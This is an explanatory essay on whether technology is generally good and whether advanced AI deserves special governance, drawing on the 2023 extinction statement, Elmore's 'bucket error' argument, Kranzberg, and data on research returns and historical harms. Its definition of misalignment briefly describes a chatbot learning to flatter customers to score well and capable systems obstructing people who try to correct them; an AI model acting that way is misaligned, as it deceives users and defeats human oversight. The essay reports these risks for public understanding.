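# Are technologies generally good, and is AI an exception? The technology bucket error and the dial of progress

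## What is the dispute about?

Many people who admire what technology has done for health, wealth and comfort expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do more of the same. Others admire the same record but think AI is an exception that should be handled differently. The two groups disagree partly about whether anyone can infer much about AI from the history of electricity or the car. They also disagree about whether a society can restrain one technology without restraining many others. People have worried about thinking machines for decades, but the argument took its present form in a few months of 2023.

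### The basic terms

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. The familiar example in 2023 was ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes prose or computer code on almost any subject. A spam filter is also AI, but it does only one job, and hardly anyone in this dispute worries about it. Much of the disagreement concerns the successors, so nobody can settle it just by inspecting existing systems.

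Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. It can arise because developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. In training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the system until its output scores well on some measure, and the system can reach a high score in a way nobody had in mind. A chatbot whose developers reward it for pleasing customers, for example, may learn to flatter them. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the fear is about systems capable enough to pursue an unintended aim through long chains of action and to obstruct people who try to correct them.

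An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a hundred million people would not meet this definition if societies later recovered, but a future in which everyone survived and permanently lost any say in what happened next would. Misalignment and deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help design a weapon, are two ways AI might bring about such an outcome.

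Special governance means rules or restraints that apply to advanced AI because of what it is, beyond the general law on products, liability and crime. A duty on developers to test a powerful system for dangerous abilities before releasing it would count, but punishing a swindler who uses a chatbot to cheat someone would not, because the ordinary law of fraud already applies.

### The exchange of 2023

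In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others in technology signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on developing next-generation AI systems. A second letter followed on 30 May. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that it was only one sentence long and did not ask for a moratorium. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the danger that AI might wipe out humanity as "a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

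The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center, compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb and thought it was not too early to set up institutions that could prevent a surprise.

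Some critics objected that the warning drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker listed exploited labour and stolen data among the harms. On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology.

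Two admirers of progress dismissed the warnings for other reasons. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, a Bloomberg column from the same week, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he saw no extinction risk in the current trajectory of AI, but he focused mostly on the statement's political weaknesses. On 6 June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) described the warnings as a moral panic.

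Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly survey of AI news, found both replies surprisingly weak for such capable authors. That June, in his essay "The Dial of Progress," he suggested as an explanation that Cowen and Andreessen believe public debate can turn only one dial, for or against progress as a whole, so a warning about AI counts against all progress. By 27 June he had discussed the essay with Russ Roberts on the economics podcast EconTalk (2023).

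Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a different complaint in *The "technology" bucket error* (2023). She argued that "technology" covers different kinds of things, so its good reputation is poor evidence about AI. She wrote the essay on 8 July and posted it on 21 September to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The forum was holding its *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, in which invited and other writers argued over whether a pause or slowdown in AI development would do more good than harm. Elmore's entry had appeared the day before, and some of the comments on it made the July essay seem relevant to her again.

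Elmore and Mowshowitz both defend the exception claim, that even people who favour technology in general should treat advanced AI differently. They differ on why others don't support it. Elmore thinks her opponents are reasoning badly, while Mowshowitz suspects that his are thinking about tactics. He says someone who sees that AI is a special case might still keep quiet, for fear that a public campaign against one technology would hurt progress on housing or energy.

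The question is more pressing in late 2026 than it was then, because heads of AI laboratories now ask for a slower pace, and they are hard to dismiss as enemies of technology. Doubters remain, too. Yglesias (2026) reported in September, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, that Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions an investor could act on.

### Four claims that people run together

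Arguments about AI and progress tend to slide between four statements:

1. Technologies have been good on the whole.
2. A new technology will probably be good.
3. AI will probably be good.
4. AI needs no special governance.

Someone can accept any of these statements without accepting the ones that follow it. That technologies have been good on the whole is a judgement about history, and accepting it doesn't require making a forecast. This is roughly Elmore's position. She thinks that progress so far has been worth its downsides, but that new technology will not always be. A favourable forecast for new technologies in general also doesn't settle the forecast for a particular one. Most people who expect the next invention to be useful would change their forecast if they learned that it was a nerve gas.

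The move from "AI will probably be good" to "AI needs no special governance" is easier to miss, as an exchange in the comments beneath Elmore's essay illustrates. Matthew Barnett, who had also written for the pause debate, told her that he did not see AI as an exception to the general trend of technology being good, because he did not expect catastrophe by default. Julian Hazell replied with a hypothetical in which AI has a 90% chance of leading to an abundant world and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Someone who believes this thinks that AI will probably be good, and can be equally optimistic about past and future technologies. They may also find a 10% chance of catastrophe much too high, particularly if it would be hard to reverse course, and so want rules for AI that nobody would want for a new kind of bicycle.

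Barnett largely agreed. He too thought that the existential risk from AI was far too high, and he strongly supported safety research, careful regulation and AI governance. He objected only to the description of AI as an exception to the rule that technology is good. Much of the dispute was therefore about the word "exception," which can mean that AI will turn out worse than other technologies, or just that it calls for different treatment. The exception claim is about treatment, so Barnett could consistently deny that AI is an exception in the first sense and still support much of what Elmore's side wants.

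The case for special rules also doesn't require that AI lead to either paradise or extinction. Nick Laing, another commenter, put the chance of a good result at over 80% and thought most of the bad outcomes would be much less severe than human extinction, such as a malicious person controlling AI or inequality severe enough to cause unrest and war. He still found the risk unacceptable.

Someone could also expect AI to go badly and still oppose special rules for it. Andreessen predicts that large companies will bend any such rules to their own advantage, and Cowen expects that talk of extinction will lead national security officials, who would rather speed AI up, to take over the issue. Neither man expects AI to go badly, but a pessimist could accept both arguments.

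### Who accepts which claim

The positions sort into four broad groups. The table is a rough guide, and some of the people in it fit their row badly.

| Group | Technologies have been good on the whole | A new technology will probably be good | AI will probably be good | AI needs no special governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General optimists | Accept | Accept | Accept | Mostly accept |
| Optimists who except AI | Accept | Accept, with exceptions such as weapons | Divided | Reject |
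| General sceptics | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Divided; AI is one worry among many |
| People who see AI as ordinary | Divided | Divided | Depends on who controls it | Lean towards accepting |

Andreessen is the clearest of the general optimists. In a manifesto on the website of his firm, a16z, he calls technology "the glory of human ambition and achievement," and he thinks AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. But he concedes that many new technologies, often ones that also did enormous good, have led to bad outcomes. Cowen's position is similar, though he fits less neatly among the optimists. In another column that year, Cowen (2023) wrote that the best of the AI pessimists were working to make AI safer, and that this work deserved encouragement. One can encourage this work and still oppose special rules, since researchers can work on safety without being legally required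 to.

Elmore and Mowshowitz are optimistic about technology in general but make an exception for AI. Barnett, Hazell and Laing make the same exception on the question of how AI should be treated. Their forecasts vary. Barnett and Laing expect AI to turn out well, Hazell gave no forecast of his own, and Elmore says that nobody knows what will happen. The group's position is awkward to hold in public. One reader of Elmore's essay, who posts as jackva, remarked that being in favour of technology except for AI does not match the standard ideologies or political divisions. In jackva's view, the error Elmore describes is a predictable product of ideology and culture and should not be attributed to individual failures of reasoning.

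The position is less odd in the circles where the argument began. These include effective altruism and progress studies, a movement of people who study how scientific and economic progress happens and want more of it. Much of the dispute is between people in these movements, which have a lot in common. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford), Clara Collier observes that both treat technology as the fundamental factor in the human condition and take an interest in how to steer it.

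General sceptics have less to do with either camp. Elmore describes people who are wary even of AI that works exactly as its makers hoped, because they distrust social change and fear that more convenience and artificiality will estrange people from their own humanity. They may well support strict rules for AI, but they don't need to claim that AI is an exception, because they have the same complaint about technology in general. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is a borderline case. The host of VoxTalks Economics' *Power and progress* (2023) introduced him as an opponent of a "cult of techno optimism" that concentrates power in the hands of a wealthy elite. But Acemoglu wants to redirect innovation so that more people share in the gains, rather than reject technology.

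People who see AI as ordinary think its dangers are of a familiar kind. An ordinary technology can still be harmful, so someone with Baker's concerns could want a great deal of law on labour and data, and might want some of it written specifically for AI. The last cell of the table is therefore only a tendency. Andreessen shares part of this outlook. He describes AI as a computer program like any other, owned and controlled by people, and he finds that reassuring. Lazar and colleagues also see people as controlling the machines, but they worry about those people.

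## Is “technology” too broad a category to be called good or bad?

Elmore took the idea of a bucket error from Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. In Salamon's example, a girl who wants to be a writer shows her teacher a story, and the teacher points out that she has misspelt "ocean." The girl denies it, bursts into tears and hides in a closet, insisting that she can be a writer.

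Her outburst makes sense if she keeps the question of whether she spelt the word correctly in the same mental "bucket" as the question of whether she can become a writer. A bucket error is treating separate questions as one, so that an answer to one forces an answer to the others. If the girl admits that "oshun" is wrong, she also has to give up on writing.

Salamon adds that the girl is protecting her belief that she could become a writer. That belief is worth keeping, and one spelling mistake is no reason to drop it. As long as the two questions share a bucket, ignoring the teacher does her less damage than deciding she has no future as a writer. *Bucket Errors*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, tells the same story. It attributes the error to putting the two questions in one bucket and treats the girl's refusal to accept the correction as an emergency measure. She believes that X (I misspelt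 a word) implies Y (I cannot be a writer). She can't accept Y, so she denies X, when she ought to deny that X implies Y.

Showing her a dictionary therefore won't help much. Salamon suggests asking what would be so bad about accepting the unwelcome information, and then taking the questions one at a time. In her example, she was trying to save money and noticed an urge to buy a pizza quickly, before she could think about the cost. She promised herself that she could still have it if she wanted it after thinking it through, and she was no longer reluctant to think about it.

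This is plausible psychology, but it rests on anecdotes. The handbook concedes that the idea "has no formal research behind it," though most people who attended the workshops recognised it. It also warns that a person can have too many buckets. If the girl put each criticism of her writing in a separate bucket, she would never notice a pattern.

### Elmore's argument

Elmore thinks that many people make a bucket error with the word "technology." Her argument has roughly five steps:

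1. What all technologies have in common is highly abstract. They apply knowledge of the natural world, and there isn't much more to say.
2. Particular technologies do very different things, and the effects of some counteract the effects of others.
3. "Technology is good" and "technology is bad" are therefore both poor guides to any particular technology.
4. Optimists arrive at "technology is good" partly by leaving weapons out of the tally.
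5. AI fits the label "weapon," or eventually "alien mind," as well as it fits "technology."

To show how little technologies share, Elmore lists a personal computer, controlled fire, a plough, a butterfly hair clip and a USB-rechargeable vape. These have no obvious common feature that bears on whether they do good. But a varied category can still be useful for prediction. New companies do everything from baking to insurance, and a bank still benefits from knowing how often new companies fail.

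Something similar could be true of technologies. People usually invent things because somebody wants them, and they can often stop using the ones that disappoint. If this is why technologies have mostly been good, we have reason to expect the next one to be good too, even if it is unlike earlier ones. Elmore would then need to argue that this process works badly for AI, perhaps because people could not undo a mistake in time. She does allow that technologies tend to increase our abilities, but those include the ability to do harm.

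She makes a stronger point when she says that technologies have opposed effects. A continuous glucose monitor helps keep a person with diabetes alive, while people write computer viruses to cause harm. If anything she understates the point, because a single technology can have opposed effects in different places. The historian Melvin Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, gives the example of the insecticide DDT. Western countries banned it after discovering that it threatened the food chain of birds, fish and eventually people, and they could afford slightly more expensive substitutes. India kept using it. Kranzberg cites World Health Organization figures that DDT cut malaria in India from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500. So even "DDT" is too broad a category to call simply good or bad, and replacing "technology" with something narrower doesn't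 guarantee a useful answer.

Kranzberg also offers an objection to Elmore. He held that technology comes in "packages, big and small." The car, for example, brought with it rubber tyres, petroleum products, highways and parking meters. Glucose monitors and computer viruses both depend on cheap electronics, so anyone who wants the monitors has to live in a world where people can write viruses. It can be reasonable to judge such a package as a whole, but the packages are much smaller than "technology." People could have the plough without accepting nerve gas, and a country can have computers and still punish people who write viruses.

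Whether "technology is good" fails as a guide depends on what it means. If it means that every technology is good, a computer virus is a counterexample, but hardly anyone believes this, and Barnett called it absurd in his comments on the essay. If it means that technology as a whole has done more good than harm, Elmore agrees, even though she calls "tech progress as a whole" a false bucket. These views are consistent, because the total can be positive even if some technologies do more harm than good. If it means that technologies are usually good, the variety among them doesn't refute it. Barnett defends a rule of thumb of this sort, which strong evidence can override.

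Elmore's argument therefore works best against people who switch between these meanings, looking at the total and then talking as if they had learned something about every item in it. Elmore quotes the definition of a bucket error from an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where Salamon published her essay. That entry compares the error to equivocation (using one word in two senses within an argument), which is a fair description of what these people do.

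### Do weapons count as technology?

On any ordinary definition they do. A chemical weapon is applied chemistry. Elmore complains that enthusiasts for progress forget weapons of mass destruction when they list the inventions that proved the Luddites wrong, and she thinks they do so because they file weapons somewhere other than under "technology." (She adds that bans on such weapons do not seem to have held the world back.)

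An optimist could put weapons back in the category. Weapons are a small fraction of all inventions, so including them would hardly weaken the claim that technologies are usually good, but they could matter a great deal if technologies are judged by the amount of harm they do. Kranzberg observed that nuclear technology offers the prospect of unlimited energy but has also brought the possibility of worldwide destruction. Elmore made much the same point in reply to Barnett, writing that she isn't sure how a category that included weapons would look in the end because of tail risks, meaning small chances of extreme outcomes. A tally of what has happened so far leaves out the danger of a future nuclear war, although that danger counts against the invention.

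The optimist could also exclude weapons on principle, and use "technology" only for things that people make to be useful without hurting anyone. That definition is reasonable, but it makes "technology is good" more or less true by definition. To apply the claim to AI, the optimist would already have to know that AI belongs in the harmless category, which is what the two sides disagree about. Technologies also move between the harmful and harmless categories. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry's remark that GPS "was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas."

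The weakest step in Elmore's argument is the claim that "weapon" describes AI as accurately as "technology" does. People make weapons to harm or threaten someone, but hardly anybody writes a translation program for that purpose. AI is more like chemistry, which people use to make both medicines and nerve gas.

"Alien mind" is her label for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at nearly all intellectual work. Whether AGI would have aims of its own is a separate dispute, but the label also suggests a single creature. *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026), by two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to thinking of AI this way. It argues that intellectual progress typically comes from large and diverse groups, and that the same should hold for AI. A future with many cooperating AI systems might not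 be any safer than one with a single superintelligence, but "an alien mind" would describe it badly. More practically, humanity has never met an alien mind, so the label gives us no past cases to base predictions on.

Elmore doesn't need to call AI either a technology or a weapon, though. She asks people who insist on "technology" how the word helps them, and whether it improves their forecasts. If AI plausibly fits several categories with different prospects, anyone who picks the most optimistic one should explain why. She sensibly advises people to use much narrower comparisons, chosen to suit the question, and to think directly about how a more intelligent entity could do harm and whether it really could happen. For example, someone predicting what a new AI model will be able to do might compare it with other machine-learning models, and possibly with the mammalian cortex.

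### What an optimist might be protecting

Elmore's optimist behaves quite differently from the girl in the closet. The girl rejects evidence about a small matter because it threatens something larger, whereas the optimist starts from the large question, whether technology is good, and infers an answer about AI from it. Elmore recalls people telling her "with a pitying smile" that everyone thinks this time is different, and they don't sound distressed. The definition she borrowed from LessWrong covers both cases because it requires only that a person lump different things together. But it leaves out the refusal to take in evidence, the part that interested Salamon most.

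Question substitution, another idea in the CFAR handbook, fits Elmore's complaint better. It means answering an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. Here the hard question is "How will AI turn out?" and the easier one is "Has technology been good to us?" The handbook describes question substitution as well researched, particularly by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, so Elmore's complaint has better support under this name than under the one she chose. The research can't show that any particular optimist is making the switch.

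On a reading closer to Salamon's, a person who denies that AI is dangerous may be protecting a true belief. Suppose a woman believes that vaccines and power stations have improved an enormous number of lives, and that the people who fought them did harm. She has good reason to keep this belief when campaigners attack it. Then somebody tells her that AI might be catastrophic. If she puts the danger of AI in the same bucket as the value of vaccines and power stations, agreeing would feel like conceding that the campaigners were right, so she denies that AI is dangerous.

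The handbook describes a similar case, in which Bryce, a college student interested in effective altruism, has a friend who keeps bringing up existential risk. Bryce shuts the conversation down every time, insisting that the topic isn't worth the time. The handbook attributes this to several questions sharing a bucket but doesn't specify which ones.

If the woman's case is typical, more evidence of AI risk might only make optimists more resistant. Assuring them first that they can worry about AI without changing their opinion of vaccines would work better. Elmore does some of this when she writes that older technologies have enhanced our lives "so much, so far, on balance." The same diagnosis would apply to some of her allies, who may refuse to accept that AI helps doctors because they fear that admitting it would mean dropping the case for caution.

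This kind of explanation makes an honest disagreement look like avoidance of an unwelcome conclusion. The girl really had misspelt the word, but the optimist may be right that the risk from AI is small, and nobody can find out by examining the optimist's motives. Whether technology is generally good and whether AI is good aren't completely separate questions either. The handbook grants that spelling bears a little on a writing career, and suggests picturing small pipes between the buckets. The record of past technologies may bear on AI in the same limited way. Someone who judged every invention in isolation would learn nothing from DDT, or from the inventions that people feared for no good reason.

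### Are tools neutral?

Philosophers of technology have long argued about the related question of whether a tool can be good or bad in itself. According to the neutrality thesis, only its uses can be. Heyndels quotes a version attributed to Noam Chomsky, in which a hammer is neutral whether its owner uses it to build a house or to crush someone's skull.

Philosophers seldom defend at length the thesis that artefacts have no moral values, but Joseph Pitt does in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”* (2014). As Heyndels reconstructs his argument, if artefacts had moral values in them, people could identify those values by observation. They can't, for example by taking a gun apart, so artefacts have none.

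Heyndels replies that a list of metal parts doesn't describe a gun as a gun. People make artefacts to do a job, so a proper description has to include what they are for, which an investigator can find out. Some cities have benches with spikes that stop homeless people from lying down. Anyone can work out the spikes' purpose, and it is plainly a moral matter. Heyndels thinks that unintended harmful functions can make an artefact morally loaded too. He also notes that because Pitt says artefacts cannot embody values, one possible artefact that does would refute Pitt's claim, even if hammers are neutral. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) also treats Pitt's as the best defence of the thesis, but rejects it.

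The political theorist Langdon Winner made a better-known challenge much earlier, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argued that technical things can embody specific forms of power and authority. For example, he claimed that the planner Robert Moses designed a set of parkway bridges to make certain places hard to reach by public transport, though other scholars have since disputed this history. His example of the atom bomb is stronger. A bomb is so lethal that its owners need a rigid, centralised chain of command to keep it from going off at the wrong moment, so even a democracy that acquires one has to run a small part of itself on authoritarian lines.

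The most quoted answer is Kranzberg's first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." Kranzberg explained that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that these differ with the circumstances, as they did with DDT. The historian Eric Schatzberg, in Schatzberg and Vinsel (2018), *Kranzberg’s First and Second Laws*, finds this explanation unclear and suspects that it amounts to the familiar idea of unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law to mean that technology is a form of human action, so it embodies human values, both good and evil.

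Elmore's argument depends little on this debate, because she is asking what will happen, while Pitt and his critics are asking where moral value lies. Pitt could accept that a country with more guns will have more shootings and still blame only the people who shoot. He could also accept that AI may end in disaster. If he is right, Elmore can no longer call chemical weapons bad in themselves, but she can still make all her claims about their consequences.

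Elmore does need the claim that technologies differ in their likely consequences, whatever their users intend. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the example of guns, which may not kill anyone by themselves but make a certain kind of killing much more likely. Kranzberg would agree, but his emphasis on circumstances is awkward for Elmore. If the effects of DDT depended so heavily on the country, then we could not determine AI's effects just by classing it as a weapon.

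The neutrality debate matters more to the question of special governance. The IEET post observes that inventors and engineers find the neutrality thesis comforting, because it seems to make users responsible for any harm, and that the thesis supports a general policy of open innovation. On that view, laws against misuse should be enough. Winner's bomb is a counterexample, since it needs an organisation built around it before anyone misuses it. Autonomous weapons also challenge the view because, as the post points out, they can kill people by themselves. Neither case proves that advanced AI needs its own rules, but anyone who says "it's only a tool" has to explain why AI is more like the hammer than like the bomb.

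### "AI" is a bucket too

The word "AI" covers programs that predict protein shapes, spam filters, and agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In *The myth of the monolith*, written for the Brookings Institution, Kerry and Mishra (2025) call AI "a sprawling field" and warn that treating it as one thing can obscure what matters about capability, safety and policy. The blogger Steve Hargadon (2026) notes in *What We're Calling AI Is Not Just One Thing* that a fair complaint about one of these technologies may not apply to another at all. The same is true of praise, since a protein model's usefulness to biologists is weak evidence about how an autonomous agent will behave.

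Some critics use this argument against people who warn of extinction. In *AI Isn’t a Radical Technology*, an essay in The Nation, Lossin and Resnikoff (2024) argue that AI is, strictly speaking, "not a technology at all." Facial recognition, translation programs and scheduling algorithms may all run machine learning in the background, they write, but "we do not call everything containing copper wires 'wiring.'" They argue that calling all of these products AI makes it look like a force that evolves by itself, and hides the people who decide to use particular products for border surveillance, mortgage approval or criminal sentencing.

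A system called "AI" may not even use AI. Lossin and Resnikoff describe a system in French supermarkets that supposedly used AI to spot shoplifters on video. The sociologist Antonio Casilli found that the "AI" was hundreds of workers in Madagascar, who watched the footage for €90 to €100 a month and messaged the shops when they saw a theft.

Elmore's own reasoning poses a problem for her, because if "technology" is too broad to be called good, "AI" may be too broad to be called dangerous. Her essay uses "AI" and "AGI" somewhat interchangeably, so a reader could think she considers even spam filters an exception to technology being generally good. The claim that AI is an exception avoids this problem because it covers only advanced AI. Protein models and spam filters are not evidence for or against it unless they share whatever makes advanced systems worrying.

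The comparison with copper wire also fits general-purpose systems less well than the products Lossin and Resnikoff list. One chatbot can translate a letter, draw up a timetable and write computer code. These uses all depend on the same system, trained by one developer, so a flaw from the training could affect all of them. Dividing the system up by use would hide what they have in common. Lossin and Resnikoff also point out that the AI of the popular imagination, with emotions and self-awareness, doesn't exist. People who claim that future AI systems will be an exception have to defend that claim as a forecast.

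How finely to divide "AI" depends on the worry. A crude formula could do as much harm as a sophisticated model in mortgage decisions, where the risk of unfairness depends on who uses a program and for what. The risk of misalignment depends on how capable a system is and how much it does without supervision. The same person can therefore want lending rules that cover all software and special rules that cover only advanced AI. The handbook's warning about too many buckets also applies to AI, since a developer who treated each misbehaving model separately would miss any fault that came from a training method the models shared.

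If jackva is right that the technology bucket error is more ideological and cultural than individual, Salamon's remedy may not be enough. A person can separate the questions privately and still be penalized for it in public, where other people expect opinions about technology to come as a set. Lossin and Resnikoff describe similar pressure in the workplace, where they say unions often do not bargain over technology at all because they fear looking like opponents of progress. Barnett sees the opposite pressure. He suspects most people are biased against new technologies, even though they happily use the ones that were new a decade ago.

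Sometimes a group does separate the questions. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won significant control over the use of AI in its members' work after a 148-day strike. According to Lossin and Resnikoff, the writers were afraid that studios would have a computer produce the first draft of a script and then pay writers much less to fix it, not that software would replace them.

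## Have past technologies been good on the whole?

Judged by health and income, past technologies have done far more good than harm. It is usually estimated that more than 40% of the world's children died before the age of five in 1800. The United Nations put the share at about 3.7% in 2023. Over the same period, life expectancy at birth rose from roughly 30 years to 73, and average income grew more than tenfold.

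In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Jones and Summers write that income per person in the United States is 25 times what it was in 1820. Life expectancy there rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018, and infant mortality fell from 100 per 1,000 births in 1915 to 5.6 in 2017. Jones and Summers also repeat a comparison by the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel. In 1900, 18% of American boys died before their first birthday, but by 2005 cumulative mortality among American males did not reach 18% until age 62.

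It is harder to say how much of this to credit to technology. Economists credit it with nearly all long-run growth in income, but partly by definition. In the growth theory that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, a country that keeps adding machines of the same kind gets less from each new one, so only rising productivity can keep income per person growing. "Productivity" here covers anything that lets people produce more with the same labour and equipment, including better management. On standard assumptions, about two-thirds of the growth comes directly from such improvements, and the rest comes from the extra equipment they make worth buying.

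There is no comparable split for health. Jones and Summers quote a review of the causes of longer life which concluded that "knowledge, science and technology are the keys to any coherent explanation." But cities also had to lay pipes before anyone could benefit from knowing that germs spread in dirty water. Some of the later gain came from anti-smoking campaigns, which used research to persuade people to give up an earlier product.

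### What a dollar of research returns

Jones and Summers ask how much society gains, on average, from each dollar it spends on innovation. They imagine a country that stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. Every later improvement arrives a year late. The country saves one year's research budget, but it is slightly poorer in every following year than it would have been.

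The benefit per dollar is then (g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y). Here g is the growth in income per person that a year of research produces, r is the discount rate (how much less money counts for each year it is delayed), and x ÷ y is research spending as a share of national income. For the United States they use 1.8% for g, 5% for r and 2.7% for research spending. A permanent gain of 1.8% is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. Dividing that by 2.7% gives 13.3, so a dollar of research returns about $13.

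The estimate depends a lot on the assumptions. At a discount rate of 7%, the return falls to $9.50. If research takes 20 years to pay off, which is much longer than most studies suggest, the return is $4.90. It is $4 if new ideas are useless until somebody builds them into new equipment and all that equipment counts as a cost.

Other corrections raise the figure. Official statistics have tended to overstate inflation, and so understate growth, because they miss improvements in quality. Correcting for the bias that an American commission estimated in 1996 brings the return to $21.50. National income also leaves out the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate, and think that allowing for health or inflation could easily bring it to $10 or $20.

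Jones and Summers's method has an advantage over case studies because it compares all research spending with all growth, and so includes failed inventions. A famous case study of hybrid corn found a return of $7 per dollar, but people rarely write case studies of inventions that failed.

However, they make no deduction for pollution. National income includes the sale of leaded petrol but not the damage to children who breathed the fumes, and it counts the hospital care of an asbestos victim as output. They also don't allow for the chance that research leads to a catastrophe, which other economists have tried to price. Their main calculation assumes that growth would stop without investment in innovation. If half of growth would happen without that investment, because people get better at their jobs, the $4 estimate would drop to $2. That is still a good return, but it is an average over everything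 researchers do, which could include a few very harmful inventions.

### Four harms and their remedies

Four of the largest harms from technologies other than weapons came from useful, popular products. The table shows roughly how large each harm was and how long people waited for a remedy.

| Harm | Size | Early warning | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Ending it prevents over 1.2 million early deaths a year, according to the UN Environment Programme | 1925, at a US government conference | US cuts from the mid-1970s; Algeria, the last user, stopped in 2021 | About 50 years to the US cuts, 96 to the end |
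| Asbestos | Over 200,000 deaths a year from exposure at work, according to the World Health Organization | 1898 | Full British ban in 1999; some countries still use it | About 100 years in Britain |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | The US government expects controls to prevent 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans born from 1890 to 2100 | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| Fossil-fuel emissions | Estimates of deaths from air pollution run from about one million to over eight million a year; warming comes on top | 1965, from White House science advisers, on carbon dioxide | First climate treaty in 1992; emissions continue | 27 years to the treaty, over 60 to a full remedy |

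The dates for asbestos and for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories. The agency attributes such delays to the fact that the costs of prevention are tangible, immediate and paid by known parties, while the costs of doing nothing usually come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. A second volume, published in 2013, added a chapter on leaded petrol. According to a summary of that volume on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site about disaster risk, delays also occurred because some companies hid or ignored evidence of danger, and scientists sometimes played it down under pressure from vested interests.

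New technology was part of the remedy in all four cases. Builders replaced asbestos with other fibres, and manufacturers found other coolants for refrigerators. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries are replacing some fossil fuels. An optimist can fairly count these as successes for technology, but a law or treaty often had to create the demand for them. When American law required cleaner exhaust, carmakers responded with the catalytic converter. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so petrol companies had to sell unleaded fuel.

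A replacement can also bring a new problem. Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, later led the development of CFCs as a safer alternative to coolants that poisoned people when refrigerators leaked. CFCs were safer in the home, but they damaged the ozone layer. Many of the chemicals that replaced them do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

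These harms are enormous, but the gains in health are far larger. About 130 million children are born each year. At the death rates of 1800, more than 50 million of them would die before the age of five, compared with about five million today. Even the highest estimate of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution is a fraction of that difference. The comparison leaves out future damage from warming, and technology isn't the only reason more children survive, but the difference is so large that even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

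### Do people fear new technologies too much?

Barnett told Elmore that he suspects people are biased against new technologies, and that this bias probably also affects how they see AI. He had no data, but he cited the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that people look for "dark linings in the silver clouds of business progress."

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a possible danger before anyone has proved it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that in its strong form the principle forbids every course of action, because doing nothing is risky too. He thinks it seems to offer guidance only because people feel losses more sharply than gains, judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, and falsely believe that nature is benign. People with these habits would tend to notice the risks of a new product and overlook the risks of going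 without it.

If that kind of bias were strong, one might expect many needless regulations. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for cases in which governments had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. When the agency was preparing its first volume, it had invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

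Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares," and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and articles. They confirmed a case only if a regulator had restricted something or ordered some other measure, and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

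Only four cases passed. Their table classes 28 of the others as real risks, including ozone loss and global warming, which critics had dismissed as scares in the 1990s. In 32 cases they thought the evidence was still unsettled. In another 11 no regulator had acted, and in seven more the critics had looked at only one of several dangers. The remaining six were trade-offs between risks, such as nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but help prevent botulism.

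Of the four confirmed false alarms, only two involved fear of a technology. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism later proved irrelevant to humans. In 1968 American regulators withdrew their 1963 approval of irradiated canned bacon after studies found ill effects in animals. International reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat.

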